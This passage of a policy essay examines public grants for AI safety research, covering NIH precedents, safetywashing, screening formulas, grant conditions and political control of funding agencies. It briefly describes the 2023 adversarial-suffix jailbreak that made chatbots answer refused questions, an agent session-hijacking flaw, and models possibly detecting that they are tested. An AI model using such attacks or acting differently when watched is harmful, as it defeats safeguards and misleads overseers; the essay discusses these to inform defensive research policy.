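Grants may also influence what researchers study more in AI safety than in biology. A safety researcher whose application is rejected can try Coefficient Giving and a few public schemes, but may otherwise have to return to ordinary computer science or join a frontier developer. Grants to early-career researchers may be especially useful. In another study that Sampat reviews, Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH postdoctoral fellowship affected how much young scientists published and whether they stayed active in research.

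### From public grants to private inventions

Papers are an incomplete measure, since the public pays for medical research mainly to get better treatments. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) therefore examined how NIH grants affected the number of patents companies obtained.

The NIH may give more money to areas that are about to produce inventions anyway, which would make its grants look more useful than they are. To avoid this, Azoulay and colleagues looked for areas that had won extra grants by luck. They sorted grants by disease, scientific field and year, and examined applications within 25 places of an institute's funding cut-off, where success was close to chance. An area with four applications in this range would win two grants on average. If it won three, it had a windfall of one grant, or about $1.6 million on average.

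Azoulay and colleagues then counted company patents that drew on research in the same area or on very similar research. They found that an extra $10 million from the NIH led to 2.7 more patents, about one for every two or three grants. If the public money had only replaced the companies' own research, the number of patents would not have risen.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly zero to just over five patents. A second method, which doesn't rely on windfalls, gave a more precise estimate of 3.2 patents, but that figure is more likely to reflect the NIH having picked areas that would have done well anyway. Few of the patents concern drugs that patients might soon take. The NIH would have to spend about $130 million to get one more patent on a drug that has reached late-stage trials.

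This is good evidence that money can increase invention in an area, but weaker evidence that it can bring new scientists into the area, because the windfalls went to people who had already submitted proposals. Azoulay and colleagues point out that their windfall method misses scientists who enter a field after hearing that funding will grow. An AI safety agency would depend heavily on those scientists, since the field has few good unfunded proposals.

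More than half of the extra patents were mainly relevant to a disease other than the one the NIH institute had paid to study. For example, the leukaemia drug Gleevec, which made Novartis $4.65 billion in its best year, was based partly on work funded by 1980s grants for research on vascular disease, according to Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*. Similarly, in computer science, Ronald Rivest had an NSF grant for "concrete computational complexity" when he helped to invent the encryption system that later made internet shopping secure.

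Unexpected uses of discoveries are nearly always welcome in medicine, but a discovery in AI safety might unexpectedly be used to build a more capable model.

### How public money helped to build HIV research

The NIH's targeted calls are too small to show what a large and lasting programme can do. Sampat notes that economists have rarely studied the biggest programmes, such as President Nixon's War on Cancer. HIV research is an encouraging example, but it is a single case.

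Doctors reported the first AIDS cases in 1981. The NIH spent a few million dollars on the disease in 1982 and more than $700 million in 1990, after activists had campaigned for years. It then set aside about a tenth of its budget for AIDS until 2015. Combination treatments arrived in the mid-1990s, and the American death rate from the disease fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

Many of the scientists who moved into AIDS research had already worked on similar topics. Robert Gallo, whose laboratory helped to show that HIV causes AIDS, had been studying related viruses that cause leukaemia. The first approved AIDS treatment, AZT, began as an unsuccessful cancer drug that a chemist had made with NIH money in the 1960s. This fits Myers's finding that scientists prefer topics close to their own. Funding for AIDS research also lasted for decades, so researchers had little reason to go back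 to their old work.

But some scientists would have studied a new and deadly epidemic even without grants, and drug companies could make large profits from a treatment. AI safety has neighbouring fields too, including computer security and machine learning, but protecting people who aren't customers is less profitable.

### How much of $100 million would be new safety research

These studies suggest two ways a grant can fail to add anything. Another funder might have paid for the project, so the grant only displaces that funder's money. Or the scientist may relabel work she would have done anyway, describing it in the funder's terms. For instance, an engineer who studies how cameras misread road signs in fog could present the same experiments as research on "the reliability of autonomous agents".

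An agency may not notice relabelling until after it has paid. According to Sampat, a congressional investigation in the 1960s complained that NIH grantees had unlimited freedom to change a project after the agency approved it. This freedom is useful in AI, where plans go out of date quickly, but it also lets a scientist win money for a safety project and then return to her usual work.

Relabelling might even mislead the economists who study grants. Myers measures distance by the terms in documents, so a scientist who borrows the vocabulary of a funding call may seem to have changed subject. Madsen and Nielsen instead grouped papers by their citations, which are probably harder to change for show.

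The table starts with $100 million in AI safety grants, adjusts for both problems, and then subtracts grants to projects that also speed up capabilities research. All the percentages are invented.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grants awarded | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Share that another funder would have paid for | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Amount left | $50 million | $70 million | $90 million |
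| Share of that amount that is relabelled | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Amount left | $25 million | $49 million | $81 million |
| Share of that amount that also speeds up capabilities | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| New research that helps only safety | $10 million | $29.4 million | $64.8 million |

In the middle case, $49 million of the work would not have happened without the grants, so additionality is 49%. Less than a third of the original money pays for new work that helps only safety. The total loss is large because the losses multiply, even though no single assumption in that column looks extreme.

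Funders may spend displaced money on other safety projects. If they did this with half of the $30 million freed in the middle case, and the same discounts for relabelling and capabilities applied, the final figure would rise from $29.4 million to $35.7 million. A public agency should therefore tell philanthropies early what it plans to fund, so that they can fund other safety work.

The agency could also learn the real percentages by following up rejected applicants as well as lottery entrants. If most of those without a grant carry out the same project within two years, the agency is adding little. If most leave AI safety altogether, its grants matter a great deal. The Swedish study shows why tracking only the winners can mislead, since grants may seem to have changed their direction when the losers changed direction too.

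Applicants to Acemoglu's agency would relabel their work at least as often, because the same software can help nurses or replace them, and an applicant can describe it either way. But the agency would have no reason to exclude every project that advances capabilities. A more capable tool for electricians would be a success if it made their skills more valuable.

### When safety research improves capabilities

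The highest percentage in the middle column is for projects that help both safety and capabilities, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. A funder could also pay for capabilities research without realising it, because many tests of safety partly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of language models a capability score that combined its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability.

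A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models are in the same order on both lists, except that the second and third are swapped. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A ρ of 1 would mean that the rankings are identical, while a ρ near 0 would mean that you could predict almost nothing about a model's safety rank from its capability rank.

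Ren and colleagues found that scores on many popular safety tests, including tests of moral knowledge and truthfulness, correlated strongly with capability. A company could raise its scores on these tests by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Scores on other tests had little connection with capability, such as those on a test of whether models behave unethically to win text-based games. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were generally more dangerous.

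They recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that general progress in AI won't solve. This matters to a public funder partly because its grants should pay for improvements that wouldn't happen otherwise. If models become more truthful as companies make them more capable, taxpayers don't need to pay for that improvement.

A correlation between models' capabilities and their scores on safety tests doesn't show that a particular project advances capabilities. A researcher might raise a truthfulness score by training a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, without teaching it any new facts. The correlation also may not last. More capable models have so far done better on tests of moral knowledge, but a model can identify what people consider right and still act differently, and a very capable one might detect that it is being tested.

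A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a test is valuable, because a test that measured nothing would also have one. Ren and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier, so a funder should repeat the calculation on current models before relying on the results.

Some researchers would accept a small advance in capabilities in return for a large gain in safety. Frontier developers spend so much on capabilities research that they might soon have made the same advance anyway, in which case funding it does little harm. Companies are also more likely to use a safety method that improves their product. But a project's size is an unreliable guide to the harm it could do, because an idea from a small, inexpensive project can spread through the whole industry, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did after starting with fairly small teams.

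### Screening for work that helps safety more

An agency could ask each applicant to predict how a project would affect both safety and capabilities, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends. Where the project changes how a model works, the agency could then measure the results. One simple score is:

extra safety = ΔS − β × ΔC

ΔS is the change in a safety test score, and ΔC is the change in a capability score. β is how many points the safety score normally rises for each one-point rise in the capability score. The agency can estimate β from existing models. The score is therefore the safety gain beyond what ordinary progress would have brought.

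Suppose a test of truthfulness normally rises by 0.8 points for each point of capability. One team's training method raises truthfulness by 6 points and capability by 5. The rise in capability would normally account for 4 of the 6 points, leaving a gain of 2 beyond ordinary progress. A second team's method raises truthfulness by 4 points and leaves capability unchanged, so all 4 points are beyond ordinary progress. If safety is the agency's only aim, it should prefer the second method, even though the first team can report a larger improvement.

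Applicants would have strong reasons to manipulate such a screen. A team whose method mainly improves programming could measure capability with a history test and truthfully report no change. It could also get an excellent safety score by making a model refuse almost every request, though such a model would be useless to the public. The agency should choose the tests itself, keep some secret until the end, and check that the model still answers harmless questions.

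Splitting a project is harder to detect. A professor could ask the agency to fund the half that makes a training method safer, while a company pays her students to make the same method faster. The agency could require applicants to list related projects and funders, but it would have to trust them to disclose plans they may not have written down yet.

The formula also misses slow effects. Interpretability research might not change any model's score during the grant, but engineers could later use the findings to design a better model. Theory is even harder to score. The Stanford physicists in the Alignment Project want to make the outcome of training more predictable, and nobody can measure in advance how much that will help people build stronger models. For such work, reviewers have to ask who else would use the result, how soon, and whether those people would have discovered it anyway.

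A strict screen could itself do harm. If any effect on capabilities led to rejection, applicants would hide such effects, and the agency would turn down some of the most useful safety research. The agency would do better to weigh the effect against the safety benefit and fund the work if the benefit is large enough. Independent testers could then compare the results with the applicant's predictions, and reviewers could consider how accurate those predictions were when the same scientist applied again. A researcher who admitted that her method might make models more capable would then have a better chance of another grant than one who hid it.

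## Whether grants and their conditions reach the companies that build AI

A funding agency can screen only its applicants, and the companies that build the most capable AI models don't need its money. Safety research at a university will therefore make those models safer only if the companies choose to adopt it or a law requires them to.

The NIH can reach companies much more easily than an AI grant agency could. *The Republic of Science Grants*, Bloomfield's draft article on how funders govern science, reports that more than 80% of basic biology laboratories in the United States receive NIH money, and that about 44% of the life-science patents granted between 1980 and 2012 cite research the NIH funded. Drug companies look to that research for products. They also can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted their evidence that it is safe and effective. An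 American AI company can release a new model without similar approval.

### Who builds frontier AI

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's research institute HAI, lists 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies made 87 (91.6%), companies and universities together made five, and a university made one on its own. The other two came from other kinds of organisation. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of the 95. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as advancing the field or attracting many citations, so the list doesn't cover every model and could miss useful small ones from universities.

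Companies also hire most of the new experts. In 2024, 62.75% of people with new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went to industry and 31.59% to academia, according to Stanford HAI. Industry's share was down from a peak of 77% in 2022, as Wally Boston notes in *AI in Academia*. It fell only because the number of new doctorates grew by 22% and academia took more of the graduates, while the number going to industry stayed about the same.

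Research on helping workers, which is Acemoglu's aim, could be useful even if OpenAI ignored it, because a small software firm can build a tool for electricians on somebody else's model. But research on how to train a model not to deceive people has to reach the few companies that train the largest models.

### How research gets from a university to a company

The simplest way for a grant to influence an AI company is through a published paper that the company reads and acts on. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, found that adding strings of apparently meaningless characters to a request could make chatbots answer questions they normally refused. They found the strings by an automated search on openly available models, and many also worked on commercial ones. The researchers warned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publishing,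 and the companies blocked the strings in the paper. The weakness remained, so people could still search for new strings.

People carry ideas into companies too. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who worked on that study, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. Samuel Bowman, who studied language models at New York University with NSF grants, went on to lead safety research at Anthropic. A fellowship programme could produce more people like them, but it couldn't stop its graduates from taking jobs in capabilities research.

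Bowman's university group also built a test called BBQ, partly with NSF funding. It checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. In one example, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a taxi, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their models' scores on BBQ. The test covers social bias, which is far from the most dangerous thing AI might do, but its use shows that frontier developers will run a publicly funded test if it is free and easy to run.

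Outside testers can also find faults that a company missed. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Government staff did the testing with OpenAI's cooperation, so the case is better evidence for independent testing than for grants.

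In all these examples, the companies also gave up little by acting on the research. Blocking a few strings or repairing a security flaw protects a company's reputation. None of the examples shows that a company would delay a profitable model because of a university's findings. Nor can they show how often companies adopt outside research, because nobody records which papers companies ignore.

Standards can spread research to companies that don't read the original papers. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI, influenced 33% of organisations. The European Union's data protection law, which carries large fines, influenced 60%. The survey covers organisations in general, so it doesn't show what frontier developers do, and an organisation can cite a framework without changing much.

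Government purchasing gives companies a stronger reason to cooperate. Current White House policy requires AI that an agency buys for a high-impact use, such as deciding who gets benefits, to be tested beforehand and monitored afterwards. Publicly funded researchers could design those tests, but a company could sell the government a carefully tested version of its model and everyone else a different one. Purchasing suits Acemoglu's aim better, since research on which tools make nurses more capable could help Medicare decide what to pay for.

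### What university researchers lack

Suppose a professor wants to know why a commercial model sometimes lies about having finished a task. Through the company's website, she can only ask it questions and record the answers. To see what happens inside the model when it lies, she needs its weights. To find out which part of its training caused it to lie, she also needs the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training.

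Companies seldom share all of this. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code and made that code fully open for only four. The most common way to release a model was to let customers send it requests while the company kept the weights.

Even simple tests are hard to interpret from outside the company. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) notes that companies reveal very little about how they filter requests or whether several models work together to produce an answer. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the professor may not know whether the model has learned to refuse or a separate filter caught the question. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

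A researcher could study a model whose weights anyone can download. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon did this, and their attack also worked on commercial products. But a result might not hold for a company's model that is much larger or was trained differently. A grant agency could pay to repeat the most important experiments on several models, and negotiate with companies for a final check on their own.

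Computing power is the other shortage. Suppose the professor wins a grant of the NIH's average size, $675,000, and spends half renting advanced AI chips at $2.50 an hour each. She could run about 15 chips for a year. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Fifteen chips are enough to examine a small model, but far too few to find out how a new method works during the training of a very large one.

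The National AI Research Resource is meant to reduce this gap. The NSF began piloting it in 2024, with contributions from other agencies and AI companies. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that the NSF announced an operations centre in September 2026 to coordinate access.

The resource would be small beside the industry even with generous funding. In 2023, a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. If all of that money went to H100s at an assumed $30,000 each, it would buy about 87,000, or 0.5% of the world's capacity. That would still be a big improvement for university safety research, but safety researchers would share the chips with biology, climate science and every other field that uses AI. The resource also can't provide a model's weights if the owner wants to keep them secret.

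Klosowski suggests stretching the supply by having universities lend each other idle computers, with agreements on who may use them and what each partner gets back. He also wants hospitals to train shared models without moving patients' records out of their own systems. His company works on this kind of technology, so he has a stake in the idea. Training models this way would do more for Acemoglu's aim than for safety research, because hospitals know far more about nursing than about controlling AI agents.

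Vincent and colleagues propose that governments build and run AI models themselves. Researchers could then study a large model in detail, and officials would learn things about AI that they can't learn by regulating it from outside. They admit that a public model may become irrelevant if it can't compete with private ones. Safety researchers might still use an older public model to develop methods, but it would be less useful for discovering what the newest models can do. Publishing every detail of the model could also help people misuse it.

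### The recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976

A funder can also try to change behaviour through grant conditions. The most encouraging precedent comes from genetic engineering.

In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into bacteria. The virus could cause tumours in animals, and nobody knew whether the altered bacteria might spread cancer to people. Berg paused the experiment after another scientist pointed out the danger. He then chaired a committee that asked researchers everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments and asked the NIH to write safety rules.

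More than 100 scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss how the work could resume. The day after the meeting ended, an NIH advisory committee adopted the meeting's recommendations as interim rules. The full guidelines followed 16 months later, in 1976. They banned a few especially dangerous experiments and required stronger precautions for riskier ones among the rest. Scientists classified their own experiments, and a committee at each institution checked that its laboratories were safe.

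Congress had given the NIH no special power to do this. The NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, and it required institutions that took its money for genetic research to apply the guidelines to all such research, even when someone else funded it. Bloomfield reports that private companies, which the guidelines did not bind, also sought the NIH's approval for their experiments. Some local governments wrote the guidelines into law. Two decades later, Congress told federal agencies to regulate a short list of very dangerous pathogens, and the agencies based their rules on the guidelines.

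Companies had good reasons to follow the guidelines in the 1970s. Congress was considering stricter laws, and a company that ignored the accepted precautions would have been harder to defend in court after an accident. Most of the expertise was in universities that already followed the rules. Fear of lawsuits and new laws also gives AI companies a reason to cooperate. But they employ much of the expertise themselves, and a rule for universities would cover only a small part of the most advanced work.

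The guidelines were also a way to avoid tougher regulation. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, rallied scientists against bills that would have regulated genetic engineering, and the agency later relaxed many of its requirements. This did little harm because the fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated. The same approach would be worse for a technology that was as dangerous as people feared.

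The NIH's rules for experiments on people reached companies more directly. In 1964, the journal *Science* reported that NIH-funded researchers had injected elderly patients with cancer cells without their consent. Two years later, the government required every institution with NIH grants to have a committee review experiments on people in advance. The FDA adopted similar rules in 1971 for companies testing new drugs, and Congress made review of federally funded studies a legal requirement in 1974. The grant condition became a rule for drug companies in just five years, but only because the FDA already controlled what they could sell.

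### The genome project's ethics programme

The NIH tried a different approach with the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003. It set aside part of the project's budget for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, rather than telling scientists how to behave. The share was 3% at first and later rose to 5%, which a 1993 law made the minimum for the NIH's genome programme. The money supported research on questions such as whether employers and insurers would use genetic tests to turn people away.

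Critics soon complained that nobody had to act on the results. In 1992, a House committee concluded that the programme had no reliable way to turn its research into policy, and called for an independent body to do so. Brundage and Bryson's warning, described earlier, is similar. Supporters can point to the 2008 law that bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic tests, since programme researchers had studied the problem for years. But Congress might have passed the law anyway, and it came 18 years after the project began.

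The programme shows that a guaranteed share of the budget can sustain research on a subject that has few powerful supporters. A similar share for AI safety would do more if the researchers worked alongside the people building models and had some say over what happened when they found a problem, but a federal funder can't arrange either inside the companies.

The project's rules on sharing data had a clearer effect. From 1997, the NIH required its largest sequencing laboratories, as a condition of their grants, to publish new stretches of DNA within 24 hours, which made an enormous amount of information public. Celera, a private company that sequenced the genome in parallel, was not bound by this condition and kept some of its data restricted for a time. Bloomfield cites research by the economist Heidi Williams which found that these restrictions reduced later research and product development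 on the affected genes by 20% to 30%.

Coral argues in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* that the Human Genome Project is a better model for governing AI than nuclear weapons are. One weakness of the comparison is that governments and charities could set the terms of the genome work because they paid for most of it, while companies are paying for most of the AI work.

### Using NIH money to restrict pathogen research

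The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an order President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, shows how severe a grant condition can be. The order is meant to stop "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could cause serious harm to society by making a pathogen deadlier, easier to spread or harder to treat. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. One scientist's violation can count against the whole institution. The order also makes compliance "material" to payment, which helps the government sue for three times its losses if a recipient lies about complying.

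These penalties frighten universities. In 2024, more than 1,200 institutions outside the NIH each received at least $1 million from it. A frontier AI developer with no life-science grants could ignore the same threat.

To address this limit, the order tells officials to write a separate strategy for research without federal money, and to propose a new law if existing powers are not enough. The government expects to need a new law from Congress to control privately funded work, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

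The order also caused confusion about what was allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the order came one day before an earlier policy was due to take effect, when universities had already prepared for that policy. The replacement was due within 120 days but took more than a year. Its final text, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal money for seven kinds of experiment and sends uncertain cases to an independent review body. Institutions must assess all their life-science research, including projects that do not look risky, and monitor some work that has no federal funding (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*).

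Huxiu reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 will stay paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on risky experiments, thinks the policy could prove too strict or too lax, depending on how officials interpret it. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the security organisation NTI welcomed the original order's effort to prevent misuse but warned that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

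An AI safety agency could easily make the same mistake. Researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people so they can test ways of detecting deception. A condition that banned "work that makes AI more deceptive" would stop those experiments along with the reckless ones. The agency would do better to list the experiments it considers risky, say what precautions make each acceptable, and promise an answer on doubtful cases within a few weeks.

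The pathogen policy hardly affects AI. According to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, it still mostly allows research done entirely on a computer, although a group of officials will monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

### Legal and practical limits on conditions

The law limits the conditions that the government can attach to grants. An agency needs authority from Congress to impose them, and the Supreme Court has held that recipients must be able to know what they are agreeing to. In cases about grants to the states, the Court has also said that conditions should relate to the purpose of the money and must not amount to coercion. In 2013, it struck down a rule that made organisations adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money for fighting AIDS, because the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use a grant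 to control what an organisation says outside the programme.

For AI, this means an agency could probably require a company to publish the results of a safety test funded by a grant, but couldn't make the company declare its support for AI regulation. A condition that applied to every model the company built, including those it paid for itself, would be harder to defend. The NIH's genetic research guidelines do reach beyond the work it funds, but they deal with the safety of the same kind of research in the same institution. A court might not accept that a grant for one small project justifies controlling a company's whole business.

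A company would probably refuse such a condition anyway. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a condition that delayed it by 30 days for extra tests would cost the company $300 million, more than seven times the $40 million announced for AI Forge. An agency has more leverage when it offers something the company can't easily buy, such as classified information about cyberattacks or access to government specialists in biological weapons.

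Agencies can rarely add rules once an award has begun (Bateyko and Levy, 2025, *One Bad NOFO?*). The paper opens with a federal housing programme that paid for security cameras to reduce crime. Some local housing officials used the cameras and facial recognition to watch their tenants, and used recordings of minor lease violations to justify evictions. The federal department said that the officials had broken no rules. It banned automated surveillance in later grants, but could do nothing about the cameras it had already paid for.

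Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 federal grant notices from 2009 to 2024 and searched them for terms such as "machine learning". After checking the results by hand, they found 407 that funded AI or encouraged recipients to use it. Only nine of those, about 2%, had conditions or selection criteria specifically about AI.

Most of the nine notices required applicants to disclose their use of AI, discouraged it, or banned it. The Library of Congress, for instance, told recipients not to make teaching materials with generative AI. A 2018 notice from the research arm of the Justice Department came closer to what a safety agency would need, because it required teams building AI tools to combat human trafficking to hand over their prototypes so that outsiders could audit them.

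The study leaves out defence and intelligence agencies. It also lacks notices from the NIH and the NSF, probably because those agencies publish them elsewhere, so it can't show how the main science funders treat AI. General rules on privacy or research ethics may cover some AI projects without mentioning AI. Still, the result suggests that most agencies have very little experience writing such conditions. The White House has done little to help, since both the Biden and Trump administrations wrote rules for the AI that agencies use or buy but left out grants.

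A safety agency could start with a few conditions that universities could easily meet and that would make their results more useful to others. It could require them to report serious dangers to the affected company before publishing, keep dangerous details secure, and share their testing software unless it could help attackers. It could also require any company that joins a funded project to let the researchers publish unfavourable results about its models. Otherwise, a company could gain a reputation for openness by joining and then block any result it disliked.

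### Grants without regulation

People who want AI companies to face legal limits can argue that a grant agency would be a distraction. Grant conditions can't bind a company that doesn't take grants, and the companies that most need limits are the least likely to apply. The pathogen order supports this view. The White House still expected to need a law for private laboratories, even though the order was backed by the NIH's whole budget and universities do much of the research in that field.

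Supporters of grants reply that a law's effectiveness depends on the tests used to enforce it. If a regulator wanted to block an AI model because it could help terrorists, it would need a way to measure that help and defend the result in court. A second laboratory repeating the test should get about the same result, and a company shouldn't be able to pass by training its model on the questions. Somebody also has to decide what score is too dangerous. This work takes years, brings little recognition, and could cost the companies money, so a public funder is a natural choice to support it.

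An example with invented numbers shows that the two arguments are compatible. Suppose a company has built a dangerous model, and there is a 60% chance that grants have produced a reliable test for the danger. Without a reliable test, the chance that the company holds the model back is 5% if it decides alone and 20% if there is a regulator. With a reliable test, the chances are 15% and 80% respectively.

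| Chance that the dangerous model is held back | No regulator | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No grants | 5% | 20% |
| Grants | 11% | 56% |

Grants raise the chance by 6 percentage points without a regulator and by 36 with one. This result depends mainly on how often companies would act on bad news voluntarily. If they did so 70% of the time instead of 15%, grants alone would raise the chance to 44%, and the regulator would matter much less. The documented cases show companies quickly fixing problems that are cheap to fix, but provide almost no evidence about expensive ones.

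A regulator could also make the companies pay for testing, as the FDA makes drug companies pay for clinical trials. That would save public money and raise far more than a grant agency could offer. But a company that designed its own test could choose one its model was likely to pass. Public grants could pay independent researchers to develop the methods and check a sample of the results, while the companies paid for the routine work.

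Waiting for a law before starting the research would be risky. If Congress created a regulator after a serious accident, officials would need tests within months, and good tests can take years to develop. The research would have some value even if no law passed, since insurers, business customers and foreign governments could use the same tests to decide which models to accept.

The opposite risk is that a successful research programme makes a law less likely. Companies could cite it as proof that the problem was being handled, much as the NIH's own rules helped to keep Congress from regulating genetic engineering. Bloomfield thinks science funders are good at choosing research and writing technical rules, but poor at enforcing them or noticing when scientists have too much freedom. Where a mistake could be disastrous, he wants a separate agency with a stronger habit of enforcement to be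 in charge. For AI, the funder would develop the tests and a regulator would decide what happens to a model that fails them.

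## Who controls the funding body

If a public agency developed the tests that a regulator used to block AI models, politicians and AI companies would have reasons to influence the agency. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has tested how much a president can change at American science agencies without a new law.

### The levers over a science agency

Congress decides each year how much an agency may spend and can attach conditions, called riders, to the money. The president nominates the head of the NIH, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss them at any time.

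The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, is involved at almost every stage. It drafts the president's budget request, releases money to agencies in instalments after Congress has approved it, and writes the general rules for federal grants. It can also withhold money for 45 days of congressional session when the president asks Congress to cancel the spending. In a "pocket rescission", the president asks so late in the financial year that the money expires before the 45 days are over. The White House made 11 such requests, worth $810 million, on 25 September 2026, five days before the financial year ended, according to *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming*, a newsletter from the law firm Akin.

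The NIH's advisory councils are a weaker check than they seem. Most grants need a council's approval, but the health secretary appoints most of the members. A council must also announce its meetings in the government's official gazette. In early 2025 the administration stopped the NIH from publishing those announcements for several weeks, which held up new grants.

Finally, an agency can cancel a grant that has begun. A president who disliked an AI safety programme could leave its director's post empty, release its money late and cancel its grants, even if Congress had voted to fund the programme in full.

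### Cancelled grants and the courts

In February 2025 the NIH began cancelling hundreds of research projects. According to the ACLU's *APHA v. NIH*, NIH staff looked for links to gender identity or to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and later to subjects such as vaccine hesitancy. The ACLU, a civil liberties group representing scientists who sued, says such cancellations had been extremely rare.

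In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that the NIH's directives were "arbitrary and capricious", a legal term for decisions made without adequate reasons. He ordered the agency to restore some of the terminated grants (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*).

In August the Supreme Court let the administration terminate $783 million in grants (SCOTUSblog, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*), because the judge probably lacked the power to restore them. But it voted 5–4 to leave in place his ruling against the directives themselves (CSPI, *NIH Grants Termination*). In January 2026 the NIH settled a separate part of the dispute by agreeing to finish reviewing stalled applications.

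As a result, scientists may have to file two lawsuits. They must challenge an agency-wide policy in a district court, but to recover money from a particular grant they must go to the Court of Federal Claims, which awards damages. Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision Prohibiting NIH from Capping Reimbursements* explains this division. Damages are a poor remedy in AI safety because the model a team planned to test may be obsolete by the time the team wins.

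The same law firm, which represented some of the plaintiffs, describes a case in which Congress had protected grants in advance. In 2025 the NIH tried to pay every university a flat 15% for overheads, such as buildings and administration, instead of the higher rates most of them had negotiated. An appeals court rejected the flat rate in January 2026, partly because a rider in the NIH's spending law prohibited it. That clearly worded rider protected universities better than the NIH's traditions did.

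Judges have also limited grant terminations at other agencies. In July 2026 Judge Indira Talwani ruled that agencies may set new priorities before they award grants but can't use later changes in priorities to cancel existing grants (Larson, *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants*). On 3 December an appeals court refused to suspend her ruling while the government appeals (Ferrarin, 2026, *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations*).

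The government has also won on some points. Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reported that in August an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on grants from two Biden-era spending laws, but said that courts can't force agencies to pay the grants out. An agency can therefore lose a case about its policy and still delay paying a research team.

### Political appointees and new awards

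In August 2025, President Trump extended political control to new grants with an order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025). Political appointees or their deputies must now discuss applications with review panels or agency staff before an agency makes an award. They must use their own judgement and may not "routinely defer" to peer reviewers, whose advice can't be binding. Where applicable, each award must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

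In May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) proposed writing these requirements into a binding rule for the whole government. The rule would also let an agency end a grant that no longer serves the agency's priorities at the time of termination. Judge Talwani had interpreted the existing rule, so the new wording could allow what she had forbidden, at least for future grants.

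The administration mainly argues that elected leaders should answer for how agencies spend public money. OMB cites a 2024 report in which Republican staff of the Senate commerce committee classified 27% of the NSF's new grants that year as supporting DEI or other left-wing ideas, up from 0.29% in 2021. These figures depend on how the staff classified the grants. In the order, the administration also complains that other researchers can't reproduce many federally funded results, and that applicants who can afford expert help are more likely to win grants.

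OMB adds that circumstances change and that taxpayers shouldn't have to keep paying for a project that is no longer useful. This argument is fairly strong for AI, where a three-year grant can outlast the problem it was meant to solve. But a programme manager could stop such a project on technical grounds, without asking whether it fits the president's priorities.

Some critics also want to reform peer review. The Federation of American Scientists agrees in *FAS Comment RE* that peer review has become slow and averse to risk, but objects that political review would add another step with no deadline, clear standards or appeal. Universities rely on multi-year grants to hire staff and admit students, and some might stop applying if an agency could cancel a grant at any time. OMB received at least 164,000 comments on the rule according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump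 Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026), or almost half a million according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

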